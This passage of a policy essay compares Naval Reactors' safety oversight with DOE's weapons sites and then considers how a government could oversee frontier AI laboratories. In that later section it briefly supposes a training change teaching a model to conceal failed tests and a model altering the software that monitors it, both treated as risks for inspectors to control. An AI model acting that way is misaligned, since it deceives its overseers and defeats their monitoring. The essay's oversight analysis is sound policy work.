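These arguments support letting Naval Reactors make its own engineering decisions, but they are less convincing against an occasional independent review. GAO's 1991 review helped Naval Reactors. A similar safety review every ten years or so would cost little and give the public evidence from outside the programme.

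### The 2018 order that narrowed the Board's access

At the weapons sites, DOE has been arguing with the Safety Board for years about what the Board may see. In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018). Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette told the Board at a hearing that the order did not hinder cooperation or stop the Board from giving independent advice, then left without taking its questions.

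Congress sided with the Board and in December 2019 changed the law to limit the Secretary's grounds for refusing access. It later told the two agencies to write down how they would work together, and they signed an agreement in February 2022. The dispute seemed to be over by then, as DOE had not refused any requests from the Board in 2021, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor*.

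### The Board in 2026

The Board now has one member, Patricia Lee, instead of five. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* reported that it fell to one when its acting chair, Thomas Summers, left. Members used to be able to stay on after their terms ended, but the 2019 law mostly stopped this, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The President is supposed to nominate a replacement within 180 days or explain the delay to a Senate committee. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns on nuclear weapons issues, says the White House has not nominated enough people.

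The Safety Board needs three members for a quorum. The law allows the chair to make recommendations and start investigations without a quorum for up to a year, but only if another member agrees. The Board has delegated some functions to its staff, so inspections and reviews can continue with a single member, but it probably could not issue a formal recommendation because there would be no other member to agree.

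Lee wrote to Congress on 10 July that the Board was having the worst access problems in its history. In January, DNFSB's *Report to Congress* had complained only of delays. In the following six months, DNFSB (2026) counted eight explicit refusals, including these:

- NNSA stopped letting the Board's staff listen to its regular safety call with the sites.
- It withdrew weekly reports from the field office at Y-12.
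- It blacked out parts of the reports that safety and engineering managers write at its Nevada site.
- It refused to release the technical reviews behind its decision to exempt two facilities at Pantex permanently from basic nuclear safety rules.
- It withheld schedules for experiments in Nevada that use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The Board also counts long delays as refusals. NNSA cut off the Board's access to databases in Nevada in February and had not restored it by July. *The Nevada Independent* was still reporting on the dispute in late November (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

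Some of the refusals have stopped safety reviews. Workers at Pantex use electrical testers on nuclear weapons during assembly and disassembly, and a faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear explosive. The Board's staff had started to review the testers and had met with NNSA twice. In March NNSA suspended its cooperation while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the subject. Four months later it had not announced a conclusion.

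### DOE's position

DOE's fullest answer is a memorandum of 10 March from two senior officials, one at NNSA and one at the cleanup office. It told field offices that the Board was an advisory body and that DOE had to protect its own independence and private deliberations. Officials were therefore not to give the Board draft standards. If they suspected that a request exceeded the Board's authority, they were to withhold the information and ask headquarters.

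DNFSB (2026), an April letter to the Secretary that includes the memorandum, argued that much of this violated the law. The statute requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary. The Secretary can refuse access to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their work, but has no general power to decide what the Board needs.

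The Board seems to have the stronger argument on draft standards. Since 2019, the law has prohibited it from publishing information about DOE's internal deliberations, which would make little sense if the Board could not see that information. The memorandum also mentioned that weapon safety is outside the Board's functions, but left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the Board access to weapons information it needs for its work.

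DOE has a stronger case for blacking out the parts of a report about buildings that are not nuclear or have no defence role, because the Board has no authority over them. The Board replies that these passages can also contain information that matters for the nuclear facilities. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right without seeing the full reports.

Some DOE officials have also said they need not answer certain requests while the Board lacks a quorum. The Board disputes this, since the law makes no such exception to the duty to cooperate. The Secretary had not replied to the April letter by 10 July, and DOE did not immediately comment when a trade publication asked, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). DOE sent Congress its annual report on its dealings with the Board in May, but it covered fiscal year 2025, which ended just before the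 refusals began (Department of Energy, 2026).

The public has also lost information, because the Board has suspended its weekly reports while it works with DOE on how to review documents for sensitive content, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

DOE was rewriting its safety rules at the time. The Board asked for drafts, including proposed changes to the rule that protects workers from radiation, but did not get them. It would normally have commented before the changes took effect, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

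On 20 November, members of Congress asked DOE's Inspector General to investigate the changes to its directives that DOE had announced in August. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked whether contractors had drafted any of the new wording and whether DOE had assessed the risks first. They were also concerned that DOE had dropped standard reporting of accidents and injuries. The Inspector General could answer these questions and might find mistakes that the Board would have caught. But the new rules are already in force, so the sites will work under them during the investigation.

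## Whether the method or the task explains the difference

Naval Reactors may have the better record mostly because it has the easier job. It develops one kind of machine for one customer and improves it from one generation to the next. The weapons sites carry out open-ended research, handle plutonium, run old plants, and look after waste dating from the Second World War. If this difference in work explains the whole gap in their records, DOE would still have had most of its accidents even if it had copied every naval practice.

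The best test would be for the two organisations to swap sites, which they have never done. But Naval Reactors handed over an old plutonium plant at Knolls to DOE's cleanup office, and several people have tried to apply naval methods to civilian reactors, the weapons sites and spacecraft.

### Advantages of the naval task

By mid-2003 Naval Reactors had developed 27 propulsion plant designs and installed them in 210 ships, about eight ships per design, according to NASA's study of the programme (NASA 2003). The reactors had run for a combined 5,400 years, and engineers drew on this experience when they wrote the requirements for the next plant. A fault on one submarine could lead to corrections on its sister ships and in later designs. The builders of the Uranium Processing Facility are unlikely to build another, so they will have little chance to use what they learn.

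The Navy, as the customer, also has an unusually strong interest in quality. A submarine's crew lives close to the reactor for months at a time, and Naval Reactors trains the people who operate it, so people who understand faults and want them fixed soon notice them. At Hanford, the neighbours and their descendants have the most to gain from a good cleanup, but they don't run the project.

Naval Reactors could also abandon a technology that fell short. In 1950 Knolls turned a civilian power project into a naval one that used liquid sodium as the coolant, and it later added work on reactors cooled by pressurised water. By the late 1950s water had proved better and the laboratory was concentrating on it, according to Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Knolls Laboratory Environmental Summary Report* (2022). Hanford's managers can change how they treat their waste, but they can't choose waste that is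 easier to treat.

The weapons sites also have far more waste. Fluor Marine Propulsion estimates that Knolls buried about 90 cubic feet of chemicals a year until 1977, and that the soil in the affected areas contains about half a curie of radioactivity. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the top half-inch of soil on a local golf course. Hanford has 54 million gallons of radioactive tank waste.

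Weak oversight may have contributed to the inherited waste, however. Much of it built up while the Atomic Energy Commission left most technical matters to its contractors, and stronger government engineers might have objected to some of the contractors' practices. They would not have objected to all of them, since Naval Reactors' own laboratories buried chemicals in the same period. But the people now in charge of Hanford did not create the waste, so it is fairer to judge them on how they deal with it.

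Secrecy could also make the naval record look better than it is, since outsiders hear much less about small incidents at the naval laboratories than at Los Alamos.

Serious contamination or high radiation doses would have been harder to hide from GAO's auditors in 1991 than a near-accident. According to Fluor Marine Propulsion, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Knolls broadly in 1999 and on a smaller scale in 2014, 2018 and 2020, and found no significant problems. An environmental inspector could still have missed a near-accident inside a reactor building. Secrecy may hide some near-accidents, but it is a poor explanation for the low doses.

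### The old plutonium plant at Knolls

The Atomic Energy Commission built the Separations Process Research Unit at Knolls in the late 1940s to test ways of extracting plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. The weapons programme directed the plant, which ran from February 1950 to October 1953, and Hanford and Savannah River later used the processes its researchers had developed. The plant only worked on a laboratory scale, according to *Demolition Completion Report for SPRU Facility* (Duggan, 2020). Duggan was the engineering manager for AECOM, which demolished the plant.

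Researchers tested the separation processes in one of the plant's two main buildings, G2, and sent the liquid waste through a tunnel to the other, H2. After the research ended, Knolls converted part of G2 into offices and kept processing waste in H2, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *SPRU Building Demolition Begins* (2022). The naval programme took over the site in March 1965, according to EECAP's *Separations Process Research Unit at Knolls Lab Information*. In 1999 Knolls announced that it no longer needed the buildings, and by April 2009 Naval Reactors had transferred all of them to the cleanup office.

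Naval Reactors had therefore looked after a contaminated weapons plant for 44 years without demolishing it. Knolls monitored the surroundings to confirm that the plant did no harm, but much of the contaminated equipment was still inside when the cleanup office arrived.

The cleanup office supervised the demolition through its own field office. Washington Group International, a subsidiary of the engineering company URS, did the work. Federal stimulus money paid for about half of the contractor's work there, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Recovery Act Funding Accelerates Building Demolition at New York SPRU Project* (2022). Naval Reactors still oversaw the laboratory next door but was no longer in charge of the plant.

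### The release in September 2010

The contractor began demolishing H2 in the open air on 23 September 2010. Six days later, a crew was cutting up the evaporator system, which had processed radioactive liquid. Duggan and the violation notice that the U.S. Department of Energy (2011) sent to the contractor describe what went wrong on 29 September:

- In the morning, the contractor's operations manager told the crew to remove and cut up the evaporator parts. The deputy project director, the work planner and the head of radiation protection did not know about it.
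- A white puff appeared as the crew cut up a condenser column. A radiation technician tested for explosive gases but not for radioactivity, then let the work resume.
- A bolt flew out of the demolition area. Technicians found raised radioactivity on it, but nobody stopped the job.
- At about noon, a contamination monitor sounded as the crew left for lunch. The technician was not there and had to come back. All four equipment operators had radioactive material on both boots.

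Knolls staff then found contamination on the ground and on some roofs outside the demolition site. More than 100 laboratory workers gave samples for testing, and none had a detectable internal dose. Project staff took several days to understand how serious the release was, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type B Accident Investigation of the September 29, 2010, Radiological Contamination Event* (2010).

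A tropical storm then brought more than seven inches of rain. Water escaped from the H2 basement through a leaking earth bank and ran onto the hillside. The water contained about 100 times as much radioactivity as the site's treatment system could legally discharge. A collection tank also overflowed, and several weeks later an electrical fault released about 630 more gallons of contaminated water.

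### What investigators found

DOE's accident board concluded that the direct cause was demolishing the evaporator parts in the open air. It gave two root causes, both failures by the contractor. According to Duggan, the contractor had not fully understood, measured or controlled the radioactive hazard, and had no effective process for checking that the building was ready before work went ahead.

Judging by the violation notice, the accident was easy to prevent. The contractor's preparation plan had 13 hold points, where somebody had to sign before work could continue, and investigators found only one signature. A survey less than two weeks before the release had found heavy contamination on the floor where the evaporators stood. The contractor nevertheless took down the warning signs, and nobody told the equipment operators where the parts had come from. The crew was supposed to keep down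 dust with a misting machine but had a fire hose instead, and for part of the job someone was using it to wash mud off a truck.

The contractor's own planners had worried that the demolition instructions lacked detail, and a review by its parent company had found the same weakness in other instructions. In July 2010, DOE assessors criticised vague instructions for another job at the site. The contractor had not dealt with the problem before it started on H2. DOE later proposed a penalty of $412,500, after a reduction for the corrections the contractor had made by then.

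DOE's assessors had found the relevant fault two months before the accident, but DOE let the demolition begin without making sure the contractor had fixed it. Under the follow-up rules GAO had seen at the neighboring naval laboratory, the field office would have had to approve and check the correction after a formal audit. That could have delayed the demolition until someone rewrote the instructions.

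The root causes do not include DOE's own supervision. But DOE halted the demolition partly to change how it oversaw the project, according to Duggan, so it probably thought its supervision had been too weak.

Time pressure may also have contributed. According to the local broadcaster Wave Farm, the investigation found that workers felt pressed by their bosses to ignore safety problems and work faster to meet a September 2011 deadline tied to the stimulus money. Los Alamos was also working to a deadline when it packed the waste drum that burst in 2014.

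### What the cleanup cost

The original order was for $67 million of work, to finish by November 2011. After the release, DOE required the contractor to put up enclosures with filtered ventilation and remove most of the contamination before it demolished anything else in the open. In February 2011 the contractor thought it could finish for $145 million. DOE agreed to pay the first $105 million and half of the next $40 million, and the contractor had to pay everything above $145 million.

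By January 2018, the contractor had billed more than $427 million and expected the total to reach about $460 million, nearly seven times the original price. DOE had paid only about $180 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Decontamination and Decommissioning Activities at the Separations Process Research Unit* (2018). The project was almost seven years behind schedule.

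The cost limit protected DOE's budget but made the project harder to manage. Federal officials believed the contractor slowed down to conserve cash once it was paying for the demolition itself. The contract had no enforceable milestones, so DOE could do little about it. The two sides also argued about who was responsible for each cost increase. The project had no approved baseline after early 2011, which left DOE with few ways to tell how far behind the work was.

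The release caused only part of the delay. Heavy rain in 2011 set off two mudslides, and the contractor said they kept it from the main demolition work for almost 16 months. The buildings were also more radioactive than DOE's first analysis had suggested. Demolition ended in July 2018.

### One plant under two overseers

The cleanup office had a serious release at the Knolls plant within a year and a half of taking over from Naval Reactors. This is weaker evidence for the naval method than it first seems, because the cleanup office was doing much riskier work. It had to take the old plant apart, while Naval Reactors had only needed to keep it secure and process some waste there.

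Naval Reactors has made similar mistakes when its laboratories did similar work. The 1986 asbestos removal at Kesselring, which also involved stripping hazardous material out of an old plant, went wrong because of poor planning and control too. In June 2012, a half-built storage building for spent fuel collapsed at the naval site in Idaho, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Accident Investigation of the June 17, 2012, Construction Accident* (2012). Naval Reactors investigated that accident itself.

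There is reason to think, though, that Naval Reactors would have demolished H2 more safely. Its stricter approach removed particular sources of radioactivity before demolition. This would probably have prevented the release, because the evaporators would have come out while the building still had a roof and walls. After the accident, DOE imposed a similar approach at far greater expense. Such precautions can waste money on a fairly clean building but be well worth the cost on a dirty one, so the overseer needs to know how contaminated the building is.

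The transfer also makes the naval safety record look better than it is. The release counts against the cleanup office, although Naval Reactors had been responsible for the contaminated equipment for most of its life. If Naval Reactors had demolished the plant in the 1970s, any accident would have counted against its own record.

The plant also gives some idea of how difficult Hanford's cleanup is. The plant's tanks held 9,600 gallons of sludge after less than four years of experiments and some later waste processing. Hanford has more than 5,000 times that volume of tank waste. If cleaning up a small research plant could cost $460 million, even the best engineers could not have made Hanford's cleanup cheap.

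The cleanup office has since had better results at Knolls with an easier job. Between 2023 and summer 2025, it demolished seven old naval buildings and restored the land, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Cleanup Crews Remove Complex at Lab Site, Opening Space for Naval Reactors* (2025). Staff had used the buildings for work such as assembling reactor components and storing uranium fuel in sealed metal cladding, but not for dissolving used fuel to extract plutonium.

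### Milton Shaw and the civilian reactor laboratories

Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover, tried to apply naval discipline to the Atomic Energy Commission's civilian reactor programme. He became the Commission's director of reactor development in 1964, with authority over reactor research at all the national laboratories. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Shaw thought the laboratories duplicated each other's work and coordinated it badly, and important members of the Commission and its congressional oversight committee agreed.

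Shaw also copied Rickover's manner. Chuck Rice recalled that after he became president of one of the contractors in Idaho, he invited his managers to a dinner, where Shaw gave a "Rickover-type tirade" and told them they were lousy managers.

Shaw's most important decision was to concentrate the civilian programme on one design, a breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal, which makes more fuel than it consumes. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* blames Shaw for strategic mistakes that had long-term safety consequences for the industry. Its writer had worked in Los Alamos's reactor division, which was suddenly dissolved during this period. The accusation that Shaw destroyed a chemistry division at the Oak Ridge laboratory appears on Energy from Thorium, a blog that promotes a rival type of reactor. These critics have a stake in the programmes that lost out, so they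 may judge Shaw's choices too harshly, but they are right that those choices left fewer designs to compare.

Naval Reactors worked on both sodium and water cooling before it settled on water, whereas Shaw narrowed the civilian programme before any breeder had shown it could compete commercially. Strict technical direction works well once engineers have a good design and need to build it properly. It is less useful for finding the best design, because that requires laboratories free enough to pursue ideas their director dislikes.

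Shaw also lacked a customer like the Navy. A submarine commander needed a reactor that could run for months underwater, and no other engine could do that. Electricity companies could already buy water-cooled reactors or burn coal, so they had no urgent need for a breeder.

The programme did produce a working sodium-cooled test reactor, the Fast Flux Test Facility at Hanford. It cost several times its first estimate and did not start up until 1980, seven years after Shaw had left, but it then ran until 1992. In 1983 Congress stopped funding the demonstration power plant that was supposed to follow it, at Clinch River in Tennessee. Naval discipline may have helped to make the test reactor reliable, but it could not create a market for breeder reactors.

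Shaw's division was responsible for both developing reactors and researching their safety. In 1973 the Commission took the safety research away from it, and Shaw resigned. The director of Naval Reactors still combines similar responsibilities. Shaw's experience suggests that how well this arrangement works depends heavily on who holds the job and on whether researchers can report bad news about a favoured project.

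### James Watkins and the Tiger Teams

James Watkins, Energy Secretary from March 1989 to January 1993, tried something similar at the weapons sites. He was a retired admiral who had served in nuclear submarines and later led the Navy. He sent groups of inspectors, known as Tiger Teams, to about 35 DOE sites. They checked whether each site was following environmental, safety and health rules and how well its managers were running it. DOE collected the findings from the last 19 inspections so that managers elsewhere could learn from them.

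The Tiger Teams' visits resembled the broad audits that Naval Reactors' headquarters carried out, but a Tiger Team left after writing down what was wrong. Naval Reactors' audits were useful in large part because it had people at its sites every day who could check whether a contractor had corrected a fault.

DOE had too few competent engineers to follow up in the same way, as the Safety Board's 1993 recommendation and Crawford's later figures showed. A large inspection can find thousands of faults in a few weeks, but someone then has to decide which matter and whether the proposed repairs will work.

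Watkins also tried to restart the reactors at Savannah River, but the work fell behind schedule. One reactor ran briefly in 1992, and DOE then shut it down permanently. By then the Cold War had ended and the government needed much less new material for weapons, so the reactors' closure is weak evidence of whether the reforms would eventually have worked.

Watkins probably did more to reveal problems than to solve them. That was still worthwhile at sites that had operated for decades with little outside scrutiny. But the inspections took up a lot of the laboratories' time, and they may have contributed to the Galvin task force's complaints about excessive oversight in 1995. Watkins had less than four years to change a department whose staff and contractors mostly stayed after he left. His reforms are weak evidence against the naval method, because he could copy its inspections much faster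 than he could train the engineers they relied on.

### NASA and the Columbia accident

NASA had more of the engineering skill that DOE lacked. In August 2002 it began an exchange with the Navy to learn how the submarine force managed safety. The exchange team's interim report, NASA (2002), listed many similarities between submarines and spacecraft. Both are complicated machines that carry people through hostile environments, and the failure of one important system can kill everyone on board.

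The report also noted that submarines and spacecraft differed in how much they relied on earlier designs, in their crews' chances of recovering from a serious failure, and in how weight and volume constrained them. A submarine designer can often add a second pump or a thicker pipe, for example, while every extra kilogram on a spacecraft has to reach orbit. These differences limit how much of the submarine record NASA could expect to reproduce.

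NASA's team had its first detailed meeting with Naval Reactors on 30 January 2003. Two days later the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The exchange stopped until April, and the team published its findings on Naval Reactors in July.

The NASA team was impressed by the programme's stable requirements, recurrent training and few management layers. The programme manager and every relevant technical manager had to agree on important decisions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers were supposed to encourage objections so that it was still examined critically. The team also found that Naval Reactors did not need a separate safety office because safety was so much a part of everyone's job.

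But the team recommended that NASA strengthen its independent safety organisations, which is nearly the opposite of Naval Reactors' arrangement. The recommendation made sense, because NASA could not assume that its programme managers would treat safety the way Naval Reactors' engineers did. The Navy used both arrangements. Its programme for keeping submarines watertight, set up after the USS Thresher sank in 1963, had a separate organisation to verify that the work met the requirements. Since both programmes had good records, a separate safety office seems neither essential nor harmful.

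The evidence behind the team's praise was fairly thin. It came largely from meetings with Naval Reactors staff, and one of the programme's own directors helped to verify the description. The team had good information about how the system was supposed to work, but it did not conduct the kind of investigation GAO had in 1991.

In its August 2003 report, the board that investigated the Columbia accident also held up Naval Reactors as a model. It was particularly interested in how the programme encouraged dissent and learned from other organisations' accidents. Before Columbia's return, NASA engineers had asked for pictures of possible damage to the wing, but shuttle managers did not obtain them. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide on exceptions, with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or budget.

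NASA created an engineering and safety centre in 2003 and later gave technical authorities a route to senior management outside the shuttle programme. This followed the naval principle that an engineer should be able to stop a manager. NASA did not put a single director in charge of both the engineering and the programme, and the board probably would not have wanted it to. NASA's leader also did not have an eight-year term like the naval director's.

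The shuttle flew another 22 missions safely before it retired in 2011. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the reforms, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three. NASA also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting the shuttle in orbit for damage. Even so, a large piece of foam came off the tank on the first flight after the accident, and NASA waited another year before it flew again. The reforms may have made NASA more willing to stop, although any agency would have been cautious so soon after losing a crew.

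### How much each explanation can bear

The task explains most of the difference in waste, cleanup costs and internal contamination. Hanford would still have enormous tanks of radioactive waste if Naval Reactors took it over. Naval Reactors has no advantage over the weapons sites in construction.

But a simple task is not enough to produce a good record. Savannah River had five reactors of the same basic type, all started up in the 1950s to make material for one customer. Its managers, like those at Naval Reactors, had decades to learn about one family of machines. Yet by 1988 there was serious doubt about whether the reactors could survive a major accident. They were far more powerful than the naval prototypes and so harder to cool, but that was a reason to have stronger engineers in charge.

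The naval method probably matters most for faults that somebody has already noticed. At H2, the contractor's planners, its parent company and DOE's assessors all criticised vague work instructions before the release. At Los Alamos, a specialist team had named a suitable absorbent, but somebody later replaced it with an organic one. Both jobs involved old radioactive waste, which made mistakes more dangerous but did not prevent anyone from checking a signature or asking a chemist to read a procedure.

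Oversight and task also affect each other. Naval Reactors' engineers could become experts because they worked on similar reactors for most of their careers. If the office had moved them from submarines to plutonium chemistry to concrete every few years, it could have kept the same interviews, inspections and signatures but lost much of the knowledge that made those checks useful. This suggests that the weapons sites should have long-serving specialists for each type of dangerous work, because expertise in submarine reactors does little to prepare an engineer to judge whether nitrate salts can be safely mixed with kitty litter.

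## Which features an AI project could reproduce

A government that wanted control over advanced AI could hire the companies that develop it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission hired Westinghouse and General Electric to work on naval reactors. The main proposals before Congress in late 2026 would instead regulate the companies and let them choose their own projects. A government that hired them, alone or with other governments, would have to decide how closely to direct their work. It could copy some features of Naval Reactors by passing a law, but others would take years to build.

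| Feature | What it would require | Main obstacle | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert government staff | Engineers who can judge how a laboratory trains and tests its models | Laboratory pay, and a small pool of experts | Money, then several years of training |
| Approval of technical decisions | The right to stop work until a government engineer signs | Few agreed engineering standards | Law or contract for the right, time for the standards |
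| Resident inspectors | Full access to staff, records and computers | Too few qualified people | Law or contract, and money |
| Reporting of small faults | A clear definition of a fault, and no penalty for reporting one | Fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or dismissal | Law in part, but mostly time |
| One long-serving director | A fixed term and control of both budget and safety | Politicians' reluctance to give up control | Law |
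| Stable contracts | Long terms and government rights to the technology | The laboratories own what they have built | Money |
| A single mission | A separate organisation that works only for the government | Much larger sales to the public | Money, and only in part |

### Nuclear oversight as a model for AI

Some writers on technology policy recommend learning from Rickover. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* attributes much of the Navy's reactor safety to an organisation inside government with technical competence and authority. ChinaTalk's *Rickover's Lessons* recommends the programme to a Congress that is taking up industrial policy for computer chips, ships and critical minerals. AI is a different problem because companies are already building it quickly, and the government struggles to control what they build.

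In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, that would have DOE test advanced AI systems and give Congress evidence for later regulation. The bill would also have DOE consider options that include nationalisation. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligent AI a threat to everyone, called the bill a great first step. But it objected that companies would not have to disclose anything before they started training a system or used it internally.

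Much of DOE's scientific expertise is in its national laboratories, which contractors run, and at the weapons sites its own staff have often been unable to judge contractors' work. If DOE asked Los Alamos to examine an AI company's model, one contractor would be checking another, and someone in the government would still have to understand the findings.

GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* lists nuclear power, aviation and drug safety among the fields where governments supervise companies that know more than the governments do. It suggests a law banning certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision.

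Krahn, by contrast, thought the government had to close the gap in knowledge. The two views are partly compatible, because an official who knows less than the laboratory can still demand documents, watch tests and halt a project after an obvious failure. But that official will struggle to tell whether a reassuring explanation is right, as happened when several groups approved the wrong absorbent at Los Alamos.

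### The government's testing institutes

The United States already has a body that tests advanced AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, previously abbreviated CAISI). It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials have recently also had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

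Its powers are hard to determine. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had still not released the text the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In practice the government has more influence than a voluntary framework would suggest. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a bill that requires government approval before each release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

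The White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 by its own count. At that time it had no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

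Both institutes could test models for a larger project, but neither was designed to direct a laboratory's engineering. Even testing requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. It suggested that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

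A draft bill called GAAIA would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and move it out of the federal standards institute, according to LawAI, a research group on AI law. CAISI would run a system in which private organisations audit AI developers. That would be a substantial budget for managing auditors, but the number of engineers it could pay for depends on how much each one costs.

### Staff for a laboratory of 5,000 people

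Suppose the project hires one AI laboratory with 5,000 employees. The table applies the staffing ratios of the two nuclear systems to it. The cost columns show the expense if matching a laboratory's offer took $500,000 or $1 million a year in salary and benefits for each government engineer. These round numbers are illustrative, and some senior researchers earn far more.

| Ratio of government staff to contractor employees | Government staff | Cost at $500,000 each | Cost at $1 million each |
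|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA, mission-critical occupations only (1 to 82) | 61 | $31 million | $61 million |
| NNSA, all federal staff in 2026 (1 to 40) | 125 | $63 million | $125 million |
| Naval Reactors, staff paid by DOE (1 to 35) | 143 | $72 million | $143 million |
| Naval Reactors, if the Navy pays for as many again (1 to 17) | 294 | $147 million | $294 million |

The first and last rows are probably the most useful to compare, because their figures are the closest to counts of experts. On these assumptions, naval-style oversight needs almost five times as many experts as NNSA's, though the last row depends on a guess about the Navy's share of the staff.

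A large project could afford even the most expensive version. If overseers earned as much as the laboratory's own staff, 294 of them would add about 6% to its payroll, and less to its total costs, because the laboratory also spends heavily on computing power to train advanced models. But the $100 million a year in the GAAIA draft would pay for only 200 people at $500,000 each, with nothing left for computers or offices. That would be enough for one laboratory at the lower naval ratio. Five laboratories of this size would need 1,470 people at the higher ratio, not far short of NNSA's whole federal workforce.

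Civil service rules are a bigger obstacle than the total cost. The ordinary federal salary scale stops just under $200,000. Congress could make an exception, as it did for DOE in the 1990s, but DOE's poor hiring choices in 1994 show that permission to hire isn't enough.

Another weakness of the ratios is that they count only people, while AI systems now do part of the laboratories' research and programming. A laboratory could double its output without hiring anyone, which would double the work its overseers had to check. The overseers could use AI to help, but if the contractor supplied that AI, they would be relying on one of its products to find faults in the others. They would need at least one independent set of tools.

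Good pay could attract experienced people within a year or so, but they would still need time to gain experience of working together as a regulator. In an AI version of Naval Reactors' training, recruits could train small models on government computers, try to make those models misbehave, and then spend time alongside a laboratory's engineers. The laboratory could teach some of the courses, as Bettis did. The government would have to keep the courses current, since a method taught at the start of a two-year programme might be obsolete by the end.

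### What a government engineer could approve

A contract could easily give the government a right of approval, for example by requiring a federal signature before any large training run starts. It is much harder to specify what the signer should check.

Suppose the laboratory wants to change how it rewards a model during training so that the model completes more long programming tasks. The change might also teach the model to conceal failed tests. A naval engineer judging a new alloy could look up how similar metals corroded and order a test at the right temperature. AI engineers have no comparable reference tables, and they often learn what a reward has taught a model only after training it. The government engineer could still ask for a trial on a smaller model, but would have to guess how well the result applied to the larger one.

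Simple prohibitions would be easier to enforce than detailed design standards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build AI that matches people at every mental task, calls for limits on what AI research systems may do on their own authority. The project's board would approve these limits, and human oversight would increase as the systems accelerated research. For example, a rule could forbid a model from changing the software that monitors it. An inspector could check compliance from records of who had permission to edit that software, without fully understanding how the model works.

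The government could also begin with ordinary computer security, where engineers already know a lot about controlling access, keeping reliable logs and protecting valuable files. It could require signatures at a few points, such as before a large training run, before a new model starts helping with the laboratory's research, and before release. Work would have to stop if a signature was missing, unlike at the H2 building at Knolls, where it went ahead anyway.

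Models also change much faster than reactors. A year-long review would be reasonable for a submarine core that has to last for decades, but several new AI models could come out in that time. Delay is expensive for a company that sells to the public. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall.

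A contracting project could reduce that pressure. If the government reimbursed the cost of training, as it reimburses a naval laboratory's costs, the company would lose less by waiting. But the government would have to resist pressure of its own, especially if it thought another country was about to overtake it.

Close direction might also slow progress on safety. AI researchers are still trying many ways to make models behave well, and a director like Milton Shaw could settle on one too early. A sensible project would let researchers run small experiments freely and require approval mainly when a system became powerful or gained access to important computers.

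### Inspectors and reports of small faults

Inspectors could start work much sooner than a full staff of approving engineers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has begun working with evaluators inside the company, its chief executive wrote in November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated similar steps for the whole industry. A government contract could go further by giving federal inspectors the full access to information that the Atomic Energy Commission demanded in 1951.

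Access doesn't guarantee that anything will change. An AI evaluator who can only write a report for the company's leaders will be more like the Safety Board's inspectors at Los Alamos than Naval Reactors' field representatives. AI inspectors would also need attractive careers in government, as the field representatives had, because their most lucrative next job could be at the company they inspect. Congress could require a waiting period before such moves, although that would make recruitment harder.

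Current reporting rules concentrate on disasters and near-disasters. According to the California State Senate, the state's advanced AI law, SB 53, gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model or a model's involvement in a major cyberattack. At the naval prototypes, a forgotten pocket dosimeter was enough for a report. To learn from small faults, an AI project would also record when someone accidentally switched off a monitor for an hour or didn't write down a test's settings.

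An AI project would first need to define a fault. The naval prototypes had written procedures and a normal operating state, so staff could recognise a slight departure from them. An AI model may do something slightly unexpected thousands of times a day, and most of those events will be harmless. Software could record them all, but engineers would have to work out which to report, and that would probably take a few years of trial and error.

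Employees also have to feel safe reporting faults. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. This is one person's account, but colleagues who believe it may keep quiet. SB 53 protects employees who reveal critical risks or violations of the law, but not necessarily those who report trivial mistakes. A project contract could extend the protection to all fault reports and exclude those reports when calculating the company's fee. A contract can't ensure that managers react calmly to the reports, which would still be necessary.

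### A director, and several governments

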